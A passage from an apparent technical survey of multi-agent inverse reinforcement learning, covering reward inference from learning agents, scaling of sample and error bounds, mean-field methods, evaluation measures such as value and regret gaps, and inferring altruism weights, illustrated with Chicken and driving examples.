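R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = λ log πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) + γλ E[ KL(πᵢ(· | s′), πᵢ′(· | s′)) ]

up to potential shaping. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two policies are, and here it corrects for the change in the agent's behaviour in the next state. The average is over the other agents' old policies. The formula depends only on how the agents update, so it holds even if the update makes them worse off.

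Two cars learning Chicken this way can go on making things worse indefinitely. Suppose both start by going half the time, with λ = 1. Going then looks terrible, so in the second round each goes only 1.8% of the time. That makes going look safe, and in the third round each goes 69% of the time. They end up alternating between about 0.2% and 73% and never reach an equilibrium. But the first two updates give two equations:

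0.5g − 0.5l = −4

0.982g − 0.018l = 0.82

The only solution is g = 1 and l = 9. As each car changes, the other faces a new opponent, which provides the variety that recordings of a single equilibrium lack.

Caliskan and colleagues tested the method on two agents that learned to cross a nine-square grid. In one game, both wanted to reach the goal and stay apart. In the other, one of them wanted to stay close. After ten rounds of learning, the correlation between learned and true rewards averaged 0.54 in the first game and 0.44 in the second. But the rewards learned in each game also correlated with the true rewards of the other game, at 0.40 and 0.32. Much of the apparent accuracy may therefore come from the desire to reach the goal, which both games share.

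An observer can check a learned reward by using it to predict the next update. If the predicted log-probabilities are within δ of the real ones, the averaged reward is off by less than λδ(1 + γ), again up to shaping. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19. However, people are unlikely to learn in such distinct rounds, and an engineer may not know when they update their policies.

### Inferring the rules instead of the preferences

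In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) use learning behaviour to infer a shared *mechanism* that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a road toll or an advertising platform's payment rule. They want to let outsiders audit such rules when the owner keeps them secret.

DIML starts with a guess at the mechanism, in the form of a neural network. At each step of a recording, it calculates what each agent would have earned from every available action, given what the others actually did. It then updates the agent's score for each action:

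new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff

A Boltzmann rule turns the scores into probabilities for the agent's next action. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeats.

In Chicken, this means measuring how sharply a driver reacts to an unexpected move by the other driver. Suppose B has yielded for so long that A's score for going is 1 higher than its score for yielding, and A goes 73% of the time. Then B goes once. With α = 0.1 and l = 9, the difference between A's scores falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and A goes 50% of the time. If l were 3, A would still go 65% of the time.

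The result depends on knowing α. An engineer who saw the same drop to 50% but assumed α = 0.2 would solve 0.8 − 0.2l = 0 and conclude that l = 4. In An and Du's simulations, DIML recovered payoff differences well when it used the right learning rule. With a wrong noise level, it predicted poorly how the agents would behave under other learning settings in every environment.

An and Du also prove that an agent's payoff differences can be recovered from its choices, separately for each combination of the others' actions, if the noise level is known and the recordings cover that combination. The proof uses a simpler model in which an agent responds directly to the others' current actions.

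DIML does not separate the mechanism from the agents' private rewards. If one driver avoids a road because of the toll and another because they dislike tunnels, DIML attributes both choices to the mechanism. A regulator who used the result to predict how other drivers would respond to the same toll would get the wrong answer. DIML also assumes that the mechanism stays fixed, so if a platform changes its payment rule during the recordings, the method could infer a single fixed rule that the platform never used.

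*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) models another kind of adaptation, in which demonstrators learn what an unfamiliar teammate wants. They start with a list of possible reward profiles for the teammate and update their beliefs as they watch. A driver who became more cautious after a near miss could fit either model. The driver may have learned that going is less rewarding than they thought, or that this partner doesn't yield. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the driver next meets someone new.

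## How errors and costs grow with the number of agents

As the number of agents increases, the number of entries in each reward function grows exponentially unless the engineer restricts the form of the reward. Errors in modelling the other agents can also add up, and some sampled estimates become noisier. The known bound on modelling errors grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but it can still quickly become useless.

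### More joint actions

If every agent has five actions, one agent's reward function has 25 entries per state with two agents, 625 with four and 390,625 with eight. A deterministic equilibrium constrains only five of these entries however many agents there are, so with eight agents the other 390,620 can take any value.

Noisy play covers more of the table, but provides few observations of each entry. Even if the seven other agents choose uniformly at random, a particular combination of their actions appears on average only once in 78,125 recordings. The number of states can also grow with the number of agents. If each car can be in ten positions and the state records every car's position, there are 100 states for two cars and 100 million for eight.

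### How many samples are enough

Freihaut and Ramponi give a bound for two players at a quantal response equilibrium. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples that is enough to estimate the feasible reward set is

γ² Rmax² |S| |A| |B| / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴ )

They assume that the engineer can choose any state and joint action and observe what happens next. The factors have the following meanings:

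- |S||A||B| is the number of combinations of a state and a joint action. The algorithm samples all of them equally often.
- ε is the permitted error, measured by a version of the Nash gap that includes the bonus for randomness. Halving it quadruples the bound.
- Rmax is the largest possible reward. Doubling it also quadruples the bound.
- 1 − γ reflects how far ahead the agents look. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000.
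- Δ is the smallest probability with which either demonstrator takes any action. Halving it multiplies the bound by 16.

The fourth power of Δ may need correcting, because a supporting lemma gives 1/(ν ν̂), which is at least 1, an upper bound that shrinks to zero as samples accumulate.

With 100 states, five actions each, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = Δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 20 trillion, so it is more useful for showing what makes the problem harder than for planning an experiment.

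Freihaut and Ramponi note that with n players, |A||B| would become the product of all the players' action counts, which grows exponentially with n. Δ would also cause a problem, because recovering an individual reward means dividing by the probability of the others' joint action. If each of seven other agents independently takes its rarest action 10% of the time, all seven do so once in 10 million steps on average.

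The paper's appendix proves an n-player bound for deterministic Nash play. The bound contains the same product of action counts but no Δ, because seeing a deterministic agent once in each state reveals its whole policy. Learning all the policies therefore takes only n|S| observations. The product, which grows exponentially with n, comes from the samples needed to learn where every joint action leads. An engineer who already knows the transitions, as in a board game, does not need those samples.

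Both results are upper bounds. They show how many samples are enough for an algorithm that spreads them evenly, but not that every algorithm needs that many in every game. Freihaut and Ramponi defend the exponential growth by noting that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow just as fast in the worst case, but many games are easier than that.

The number of transitions to estimate also depends on the goal. An engineer who wants only agent i's averaged reward against its current partners can choose i's action, let the others play as usual and record the next state. This leaves five averaged transitions to estimate per state, regardless of the number of partners, but the result describes i's incentives only against those partners.

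### Errors in modelling the others

IESAR, which solves a separate single-agent problem for each player, needs a model of the other players' policies. Let c be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between an imitated policy and the real one. At c = 0.01, an imitator does something different from the agent it copies in at most one decision in 100. Fu and colleagues compare the return of the newly trained policy among the imitators with the return of the demonstrator among its real partners. In a game of N agents, the difference is at most

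ε + 2 rmax c (N − 1) / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the error of the single-agent method and rmax the largest reward. (The theorem as printed has N instead of N − 1, but the proof gives N − 1.)

In the proof, the chance that at least one of the N − 1 imitators departs from its original in a given step is at most (N − 1)c. The chance that the run has diverged after t steps is therefore at most t(N − 1)c. Summing the discounted effect on later rewards gives the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

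For rmax = 1, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the second term is 2(N − 1), which is 2 for two agents, 6 for four and 10 for six. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, so the bound holds trivially for six or more agents. To keep the term at 1 with eight agents, each imitator could differ from its original in only about one decision in 1,400.

A car trained this way eventually drives among the real agents instead of the imitators. That switch can change its return by the same amount again, so the second term is 4(N − 1).

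Small modelling errors can also distort the learned reward. Suppose car A meets seven other cars at once. If A goes, it gains g if all the others yield and loses l if at least one of them goes. Each of the others goes 1% of the time, so A's risk of losing l is 6.8%. With the usual g = 1 and l = 9, going is worthwhile whenever this risk is below 10%, so A goes.

If the imitators go 2% of the time, the risk in the engineer's model is 13.2%, and A's choice makes sense in that model only if l is at most 6.6g. The algorithm then rules out the true reward and underestimates how much A wants to avoid crashes. With only one other car, the same error would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, and the true reward would still fit A's choice.

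Errors do not always add up like this, because some cancel, and even a bad imitator does no harm if it never comes near A. For one-shot games, Fu and colleagues bound the trained policies' extra Nash gap by 2Nε. Their proof replaces the demonstrators with trained policies one at a time, and each replacement can add an error of ε.

### Noise from the others' choices

Algorithms usually estimate averages over the other agents' actions from samples, and MAMQL uses a single recorded next state for part of this calculation. More agents can make such samples noisier. Suppose each other car independently delays car A by one second with probability 1/2. The standard deviation of the total delay is 0.5 seconds with one other car and 5 seconds with 100. Estimating the average delay with a standard error of 0.1 seconds therefore takes 25 runs with one other car and 2,500 with 100.

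This growth depends on the reward. If A's reward depends on the *share* of other cars that get in its way, increasing the number of other cars from one to 100 cuts the reward's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05. If the reward stays within a fixed range, its standard deviation cannot exceed half the width of that range.

The closest measurements come from cooperative reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and each agent adjusts its policy towards actions that led to high returns. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance of one agent's estimated adjustment as

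σ²(own choices) + (N − 1) σ²(others' choices)

and reports that the variance grew linearly with N in a simulated congestion game. The formula builds on *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), which derives how much variance the other agents' sampled actions add. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also finds roughly linear growth, but in an upper bound on the variance.

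Low variance does not guarantee a useful estimate. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which the variance falls as the number of agents grows, but the chance of adjusting a policy in the right direction falls exponentially. For example, suppose that agents choose 0 or 1 at random and share a reward of 1 only if they all choose 1. Two agents succeed in one run out of 4, and eight agents in one run out of 256. With eight agents, the reward has low variance because it is almost always zero, but its standard deviation is 16 times its average, compared with 1.7 times for two agents.

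These results matter for methods that train co-learners, such as MA-AIRL, but they do not show how accurate the inferred rewards are. No one appears to have measured how that accuracy changes as agents join a general-sum game, and published general-sum experiments have too few agents to show it. The experiments described so far that have known rewards mostly use two to four agents. Keep-Away and Freihaut and Ramponi's grids have two, while the simulated auctions and Haynam and colleagues' junction have four.

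### Restricting the reward

An engineer can limit the number of unknowns in the reward function by assuming it has a simple form. The table shows how many unknowns one agent's reward has per state when every agent has five actions.

| Assumption | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 625 | 390,625 |
| Only the two nearest neighbours matter | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Only the number of others taking each action matters | 25 | 175 | 1,650 |
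| Linearly separable | 9 | 17 | 33 |

Separable rewards have the fewest unknowns but cannot describe Chicken. Rewards limited to neighbours can describe Chicken between nearby cars, and they suit problems such as traffic, where distant agents rarely matter. But if the engineer leaves out an agent that matters, its influence on another agent will look like that other agent's preference. A driver who waits at a green light for an approaching ambulance will seem to enjoy waiting if the ambulance is not among the neighbours.

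Another option is to let all agents share one reward function, or at least its parameters. A recording of 100 agents then provides 100 examples of the same reward instead of one example of each of 100 rewards. But if the agents' rewards differ, the shared reward can be wrong for all of them. For example, if half the drivers go 90% of the time in some situation and the other half go 10% of the time, then with β = 1, going is better by 2.2 for the first group and worse by 2.2 for the second. The pooled rate is 50%, so the shared reward assigns equal value to going and not going.

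### Mean-field IRL

*Mean-field* methods combine a shared reward with the assumption that only the distribution of the other agents matters. The *mean field* μ(s) is the fraction of agents in state s, and every agent has the same reward function r(s, a, μ). If everyone follows policy π, the distribution changes from one step to the next according to

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ)

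where P gives the transition probabilities and the sum is over states and actions. Suppose 60% of drivers use the north road and 40% the south. If 10% of the northern drivers and 20% of the southern ones switch, the new share in the north is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. At a mean-field equilibrium, π is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows π.

An early method treated the whole population as one agent that maximises the average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is valid only if the agents fully cooperate. For example, suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Nobody gains by leaving the second road, so everyone uses it and drives for an hour. An even split would cut the average to 45 minutes.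 An algorithm that assumes the drivers maximise their average reward has to attribute the crowding to something besides travel time, perhaps a liking for the second road itself.

Their own method, MFIRL, estimates the mean field from the recordings, holds it fixed and looks for a reward under which the demonstrated policy is a best response to that mean field. This resembles IESAR, with one crowd in place of many separate partners. The method allows larger experiments, with 100 agents in each of five numerical models and 64 on each side of a simulated battle. Chen and colleagues prove that the true reward solves their equation given unlimited data, but a reward of zero everywhere also solves it, as usual.

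*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the approach to noisy demonstrators. Its method, MF-AIRL, works like MA-AIRL but uses the recorded mean field in place of the other agents. In one test, the agents were firms deciding whether to invest in product quality. The researchers learned rewards from 100 recorded runs, then changed the transition probabilities and computed a new equilibrium under the true reward. They then trained a policy on each learned reward against that equilibrium's mean field. The deviation in the table is the KL divergence from the equilibrium policy, summed over states and time steps.

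| Reward used | Policy deviation | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −35.87 |
| MF-AIRL | 0.24 | −35.19 |
| MFIRL | 0.78 | −35.92 |
| Population treated as one agent | 1.06 | −37.73 |

MF-AIRL had the smallest deviation in all five tasks, but its policy was not always close to the equilibrium. In a task where agents choose between left and right, it earned −1.70, compared with −0.64 for the equilibrium policy. MF-AIRL's policy could also earn more than the equilibrium policy, because the equilibrium policy maximises a bonus for randomness as well as reward. The demonstrators had the kind of noise that MF-AIRL assumes. When they played an exact equilibrium instead, in tests where the transitions did not change, MFIRL had a slightly smaller deviation than MF-AIRL in every task.

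The demonstrations in these tests came from a computed mean-field equilibrium with identical agents, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a real crowd, whose members differ. A mean-field model omits differences in what individuals want, what they can do and how they affect others. It cannot represent a driver who yields to one particular rival or a mouse that follows a particular leader. It also assumes that no single agent can noticeably change the distribution, so it cannot represent threats and retaliation between individuals.

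In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues restore some of these differences by giving each recording a hidden type. Their algorithm infers the type from the behaviour and learns a reward that depends on that type. They applied the algorithm to New York taxi data, assuming two types of driver who might, for example, prefer trips of different lengths. In one setting, the new policy and prices raised drivers' average profit by 2.8% but reduced the number of passengers served by 0.4%.

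In this model, though, drivers of each type play a separate game and respond only to the distribution of their own type, whereas real taxi drivers of both types compete for the same passengers. The profit figures also rely on a profit function that varies by type and that the method represents with a neural network, so they do not test whether the method recovered what the drivers wanted.

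## Why matching the demonstrators' returns is not enough

The profit figures in the taxi experiment are average returns. Researchers also judge learned rewards and policies by several other measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | How much the trained agents and the demonstrators earn | What happens when one agent changes its behaviour |
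| Action error | Actions in the states that the demonstrators visited | Actions in all other states |
| Mean squared reward error | The values of the learned and true rewards | Whether a difference in value affects behaviour |
| Pearson correlation | How close the two sets of rewards come to a straight-line relationship | Small differences that decide which action is best |
| Spearman correlation | The order of the two sets of rewards | How much better one outcome is than another |
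| Nash gap | What one agent could gain by deviating alone | Low returns at a poor equilibrium |
| Performance with new partners | Returns with particular partners | Problems with partners outside the test |

### Measures of the reward

In Chicken, car A's true rewards are 0 if both cars yield, −1 if only A yields, 1 if only A goes and −10 if they crash. The table gives four sets of learned rewards for A, with the outcomes in the same order.

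| Learned rewards | Squared error | Pearson | Spearman | What a car trained on them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 7, −15 | 25.5 | 1 | 1 | Goes if its partner goes less than 10% of the time |
| 0, 19, 1, 10 | 200 | −0.32 | −0.6 | Goes if its partner goes less than 10% of the time |
| 2, −1, 1, −10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | Always yields |
| 0, −1, 1, −1.1 | 19.8 | 0.69 | 1 | Goes if its partner goes less than 91% of the time |

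The first row doubles the true rewards and adds 5, which doesn't change A's behaviour. Its squared error is still larger than that of the last two rows, which both produce bad drivers. The second row adds 20 whenever the other car goes. A cannot influence that, so the addition is harmless in a one-shot game, but it makes both correlations negative. The last row puts the rewards in the right order, so its Spearman correlation is perfect, yet a car trained on it loses 4 per meeting with partners who go half the time.

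In multi-step games, potential shaping also lowers the correlations without affecting behaviour, as long as the environment stays the same. The EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) removes shaping by converting both rewards to a standard form, then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the converted rewards. Rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive scale factor have a distance of 0. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward in situations unlike its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. Tran and colleagues separate the states that a task visits from those it does not, which makes such inaccuracies easier to find.

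Average return is a weak test of a reward if researchers measure it on the policy they trained while inferring that reward. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), agents learned the desired behaviour in simulated robot tasks during inference, but new agents trained on the finished reward did not. The imitation method GAIL is an extreme case. Like MA-AIRL, it trains a discriminator, but according to *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, once imitation is perfect the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so no reward can be extracted from it.

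### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues compare two standards for a learned policy π̂. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses if everyone follows π̂ instead of the demonstrated policy πᴱ:

Value gap = max over i of [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π̂) ]

The *regret gap* compares the agents' incentives to deviate:

Regret gap = Gap(π̂) − Gap(πᴱ)

Here Gap is the Nash gap. If the demonstrators are at a Nash equilibrium, their Nash gap is zero, so the regret gap equals the Nash gap of the learned policy.

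Suppose two neighbours can each help the other every week. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The demonstrators help each other until someone refuses, and after that neither ever helps again. With γ = 0.9, helping each other is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each neighbour. A neighbour who refuses gets 3 in the first week and nothing afterwards. Neither neighbour has a reason to refuse, so the recordings show only help.

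An algorithm that copies these recordings has no data on what to do after a refusal. Suppose its policy is to keep helping even then. If both neighbours follow this policy, each earns 20, so the value gap is zero, as is the action error in the recorded states. But a neighbour who always refuses gets 3 every week, or 30 in total, so the Nash gap is 30 − 20 = 10. The neighbour who keeps helping earns −10. With γ = 0.99, the Nash gap is 100.

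Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts. For a neighbour who always refuses, they are:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return from deviating against the learned policy instead of the demonstrators | 30 − 3 | 27 |
| Gain from deviating against the demonstrators | 3 − 20 | −17 |
| Ordinary value gap | 20 − 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 |

Copying the recorded behaviour controls only the third part. The first part depends on how the demonstrators would have responded to a refusal, which nobody recorded.

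The size of the problem depends on how the algorithm sets the policy's behavior after a refusal. If the policy then helps with probability p, refusing is worth 3 + 27p, which exceeds the 20 from cooperating only when p is above 63%. A policy that acts at random in unfamiliar states helps half the time, so refusing is worth 16.5 and cooperating is still better. But if helping reduced the helper's payoff by 2 instead of 1, cooperating would be worth only 10, and refusing would be better even against the random policy.

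Tang and colleagues use a game of H steps to prove that a policy can match the demonstrators' returns and still have a large regret gap. The learned policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrators do, so the value gap is zero under every reward function, but the regret gap is H − 2. Both agents receive the same reward, so the deviation behind this regret gap would benefit them both. A large regret gap means that a policy is unstable, but the deviation need not harm anyone.

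A small regret gap does not guarantee a good return either. In the earlier example, two agents each earn 1 if both turn left and 2 if both turn right. If the demonstrators turn right and the learners turn left, the regret gap is zero but the value gap is 1. With a single agent, the two gaps are always equal, because the best possible return does not depend on anyone else's policy.

### How much the recordings must cover

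Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, bound the Nash gap of behavioural cloning, which copies how often the demonstrators take each action in each state. For two-player zero-sum games and N recorded runs, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Gap(π̂) ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N )

|A| is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. In this bound, the Nash gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating.

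C measures how poorly the demonstrations cover the states that players would reach by deviating. Player A's deviation is the best response to B's learned policy, played against the real B. For each state, A's ratio is the share of time that A would spend there after deviating, divided by the share of time that the demonstrators spent there. C is A's largest ratio plus B's largest ratio, which is calculated the same way. It is at least 2, and it is infinite if either deviation leads to a state that the demonstrators never visited.

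The same ratio, C, is useful for the neighbours, although their game is not zero-sum. After a refusal, they spend the rest of the game in a state that is missing from the recordings, so C is infinite and the bound is useless. If 1% of the recorded pairs had already fallen out when the recording began, C would be about 90, because a neighbour who always refuses spends about 90% of the discounted time in that state, compared with 1% for the demonstrators. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of C, so it would be about 8,000 times the number needed with perfect coverage.

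Even with perfect coverage, the bound for 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 requires about 88 billion runs to guarantee a Nash gap of at most 1. Cloning may need far fewer in practice, but an engineer usually cannot calculate C in advance, because the best response depends on the unknown rewards.

Freihaut and colleagues also prove that no method can always succeed from recordings alone. For any such method, there is a zero-sum game with infinite C in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited recordings. Knowing the transitions does not help there, although it would in Tang and colleagues' game, because the learner could steer back to familiar states.

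The recordings must cover the best responses to any policy that the algorithm might return, including responses that would be foolish against the demonstrators. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show why it is not enough to cover the states that a sensible opponent would visit against the demonstrators. Player B can either end the contest or enter a second round that A, playing well, wins on average. B never enters against the real A, so the recordings do not show how A plays that round. Once a learned policy replaces A, B may profit by entering.

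### When no useful guarantee is possible

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) work out when a small imitation error guarantees a small Nash gap. If the demonstrators visit every state and the learner matches the frequency of every joint action in every state, the learner has copied the equilibrium exactly, so the Nash gap is zero.

Matching only how often the demonstrators visit each state is not enough, even if they visit every state, because different actions can produce the same visit frequencies but very different rewards. In one three-state game, a policy that matches the demonstrators' visit frequencies has a Nash gap of at least (5/3)/(1 − γ), or about 17 at γ = 0.9.

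Real algorithms also make small errors in the actions. Let ε be the average total difference between a player's learned and demonstrated action probabilities, for whichever player has the largest. The value gap of n players is then at most nε/(1 − γ)² when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The Nash gap has a similar bound if each demonstrator's policy is *dominant*, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do:

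Gap(π̂) ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

The two cooks with individual rewards meet this condition, since cooking is always better for each of them. With two players and γ = 0.9, the bound is 400ε. The Nash gap cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, ε must be at most 0.0025, which corresponds to a different action in about one decision in 800.

The demonstrators' policies are not dominant in the neighbours' game or in Chicken. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues measure how much a player's best response can change when the others' policies change by ε. They call the limit δ(ε), which is unrelated to the δ in the previous bound, and prove that

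Gap(π̂) ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)²

δ(ε) lies between 0, for dominant policies, and 2, when the best response can change completely. At 2, the bound is larger than the greatest possible Nash gap, so it guarantees nothing. This can happen even when the demonstrators visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which the learner's only error is in a state that the demonstrators reach after a long delay. The error barely affects ε but completely reverses the other player's best response.

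A policy can be close to equilibrium even when the bound on its Nash gap is too loose to be useful. At the equilibrium of Chicken where both cars randomise, each goes 10% of the time. If B's learned policy is to go 9.9% of the time, A's best response jumps from a mixture to always going, so δ(ε) is at least 1.8. On the scale of the Chicken rewards, the bound is then about 18, which is more than the whole range of possible payoffs, while the actual Nash gap is 0.009. The bound is this loose because it depends on how much A's behaviour would change, even when A gains almost nothing from the change. Entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for acting more randomly, makes best responses change more gradually and can improve the bound.

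Bergerault and colleagues also consider the smallest Nash gap that a policy with a given imitation error could have. They prove that calculating it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even in a one-shot game between two players with known rewards.

### Asking the demonstrators

Asking the neighbours one question, "Would you help after a refusal?", would be enough to fix the learned policy. For larger games, Tang and colleagues propose two methods. MALICE uses recordings that include every state, and gives more weight to errors in states that a deviating agent would visit often. In BLADES, the learner tries out deviations and the demonstrators say what they would do in the states it reaches. Both methods guarantee a regret gap at most proportional to the remaining error, the number of steps and the largest loss a single mistake can cause.

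Without the reweighting in MALICE, the bound is also divided by the share of time that the demonstrators spend in their least visited state. If that share is 0.1%, the bound is 1,000 times as large. This applies to both IRL and cloning. For a single agent, IRL has a better guarantee than cloning because it tries out its policy in the environment, but those trials do not reveal how the demonstrators would respond to a deviation.

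MALICE and BLADES check every possible deviation, which is impractical in all but the smallest games. Two agents racing to a goal on a nine-square grid can be in 72 joint positions. With four moves in each, one agent has about 10⁴³ deterministic policies to choose from. The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues propose cheaper methods:

| Method | How it chooses where to ask | Increase in questions when the permitted Nash gap halves |
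|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Follows the best response to the current learned policy, which another program must supply | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Looks for states where the learner and the demonstrators disagree most | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Learns to reach every state it can, records the demonstrators' actions there, then clones them | 4 times |

In the grid race, the Nash gap of cloning stayed roughly constant regardless of the number of recordings. The gap fell with MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM as the number of questions grew, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions than MURMAIL.

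Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, reduce the need for coverage by describing states with features, so that a learner can apply what it saw in one state to similar states. In the same grid race, cloning failed with two sets of features, but its Nash gap fell to zero with features from a simple neural network. The features must make related states look alike without hiding differences that matter. If all states had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the learner could not tell a refusal from an offer of help.

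Viano and colleagues also tested learned Connect Four players against opponents of different strengths. The learned player moved first, so perfect play would always win. Cloning won none of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it and 54% against the weakest opponent. A method that explored and asked a perfect solver for moves won 21% and 97%, respectively.

Researchers can query a solver about any position as often as they like, but people may not know, or may misjudge, what they would do in a situation they have never faced. Exploring can also be dangerous, since testing how other drivers respond would require a car to drive badly.

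### What changes when an algorithm infers a reward

The impossibility results also apply to reward inference. An algorithm that infers rewards from recordings and then trains a policy on those rewards still turns recordings into a policy, so it fails in some games. In the neighbours' game, for example, a reward of 2 for helping and 0 for refusing fits the recordings perfectly. A neighbour trained on this reward helps unconditionally, and the Nash gap is again 10. The depot game gave a similar result.

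But with a reward, unlike a copied policy, the engineer can work out what must follow a refusal without ever seeing one, and can train a policy that responds to one. Suppose the engineer knows that helping lowers a neighbour's payoff by 1 and receiving help raises it by 3. Unconditional help is then not an equilibrium, so the recordings imply that a refusal must have consequences. Refusing is unprofitable only if the other neighbour would then help at most 63% of the time, assuming a constant rate.

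The impossibility results do not rule this out, because they assume that the engineer cannot exclude the games in which learning fails. An engineer who knows the form of the reward may be able to exclude those games, as in the case of the bidder with one unknown valuation.

Even an engineer who knew the true rewards could not tell from them whether the demonstrators would respond by withholding help forever or for only a few weeks. Never helping is also an equilibrium, with a Nash gap of zero and a value gap of 20. The engineer would therefore need to use the recordings twice, first to infer the rewards and then to choose an equilibrium that matches the observed behaviour.

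Tang and colleagues look for a policy whose regret is close to the demonstrators' under a class of rewards, instead of choosing a single reward. In one of their examples, the true rewards are those of the two agents who turn left or right, while the learned rewards are 1 for both ways of coordinating. Choosing at random is an equilibrium under the learned rewards, but under the true ones either agent could gain 0.25 by always turning right.

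## Telling cooperative motives from competitive ones

When a driver lets another car in, they may care about the other person or may only want to avoid a crash. An engineer who plans to train a car on that driver's reward needs to know which, because the two motives lead to different behaviour when yielding would delay the driver and there is no risk of a crash.

A simple way to describe the difference is to write an agent's reward as

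own payoff + w × the other's payoff

An agent with w = 0 cares only about its own payoff. With w = 1 it cares about both agents' payoffs equally, and with w = −1 it cares only about how far its payoff exceeds the other agent's.

### What a choice reveals about the weight

Suppose agent A can take a private gem, which gives A a reward of 1 and B nothing, or join B at a joint gem, which gives each of them 6. If A maximizes its own reward plus w times B's, it prefers the joint gem when 6 + 6w > 1, or w > −5/6. An altruistic agent, a selfish one and a mildly spiteful one would therefore all choose the joint gem.

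If an option changes A's payoff by x and B's by y, A chooses it only if x + wy is at least zero, where w is the weight A places on B's payoff. If A chooses an option that benefits both agents, we can rule out only strong hostility toward B. We learn much more about w from choices where one agent gains and the other loses.

| A's choice | Change for A | Change for B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
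| Joins B at the joint gem | +5 | +6 | w ≥ −5/6 |
| Takes a private gem on the way, which delays the joint gem by one step | +0.4 | −0.6 | w ≤ 2/3 |
| Pays 1 to give B help worth 3 | −1 | +3 | w ≥ 1/3 |

The second row assumes γ = 0.9, so a delay of one step cuts the value of the joint gem from 6 to 5.4.

Successful coordination is therefore poor evidence of a cooperative motive. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) presents a test for whether recorded behaviour is consistent with Pareto-efficient coordination, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. Two selfish agents who always choose the joint gem would pass this test.

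When the engineer does not know the payoffs, w is also easy to confuse with other motives. Driver A goes 27% of the time in a town where other drivers go only 5% of the time. A special dislike of conflict would explain this, as would a false belief that 20% of drivers go. So would w = 1 with the ordinary Chicken payoffs and accurate beliefs. In that case, going gains nothing when B yields, because B's loss of 1 cancels A's gain of 1, and a crash is worse than yielding by 20, because both cars lose 10. On average, going is worse by 0.05 × 20 = 1, as in the other two explanations. To separate altruism from dislike of conflict, the engineer could watch A on a road where A knows that everyone yields. With β = 1, an A who dislikes conflict would go 73% of the time there, and an altruistic A 50%.

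A car that drives cautiously may never create the situations that reveal w. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2021) simulates a car trying to change lanes near another driver. The driver's own payoff has weight 1 − α and the car's has weight α, so w = α/(1 − α). The table shows the payoffs, with the car's first.

| | Driver makes room | Driver stays ahead |
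|---|---|---|
| **Merge ahead** | 3, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Nudge towards the lane** | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **Merge behind** | 0, −2 | 1, 3 |

If the car tries to merge ahead, the driver makes room only when α is above 5/18. If it nudges, the threshold is 1/2. Merging behind reveals nothing about α, because the driver then stays ahead whatever its value. With a uniform prior over α from 0 to 1, the car's expected payoff is about −0.6 for merging ahead, 0.5 for nudging and 1 for merging behind. The car therefore merges behind and, having learned nothing about α, does the same next time, even if every driver would have made room.

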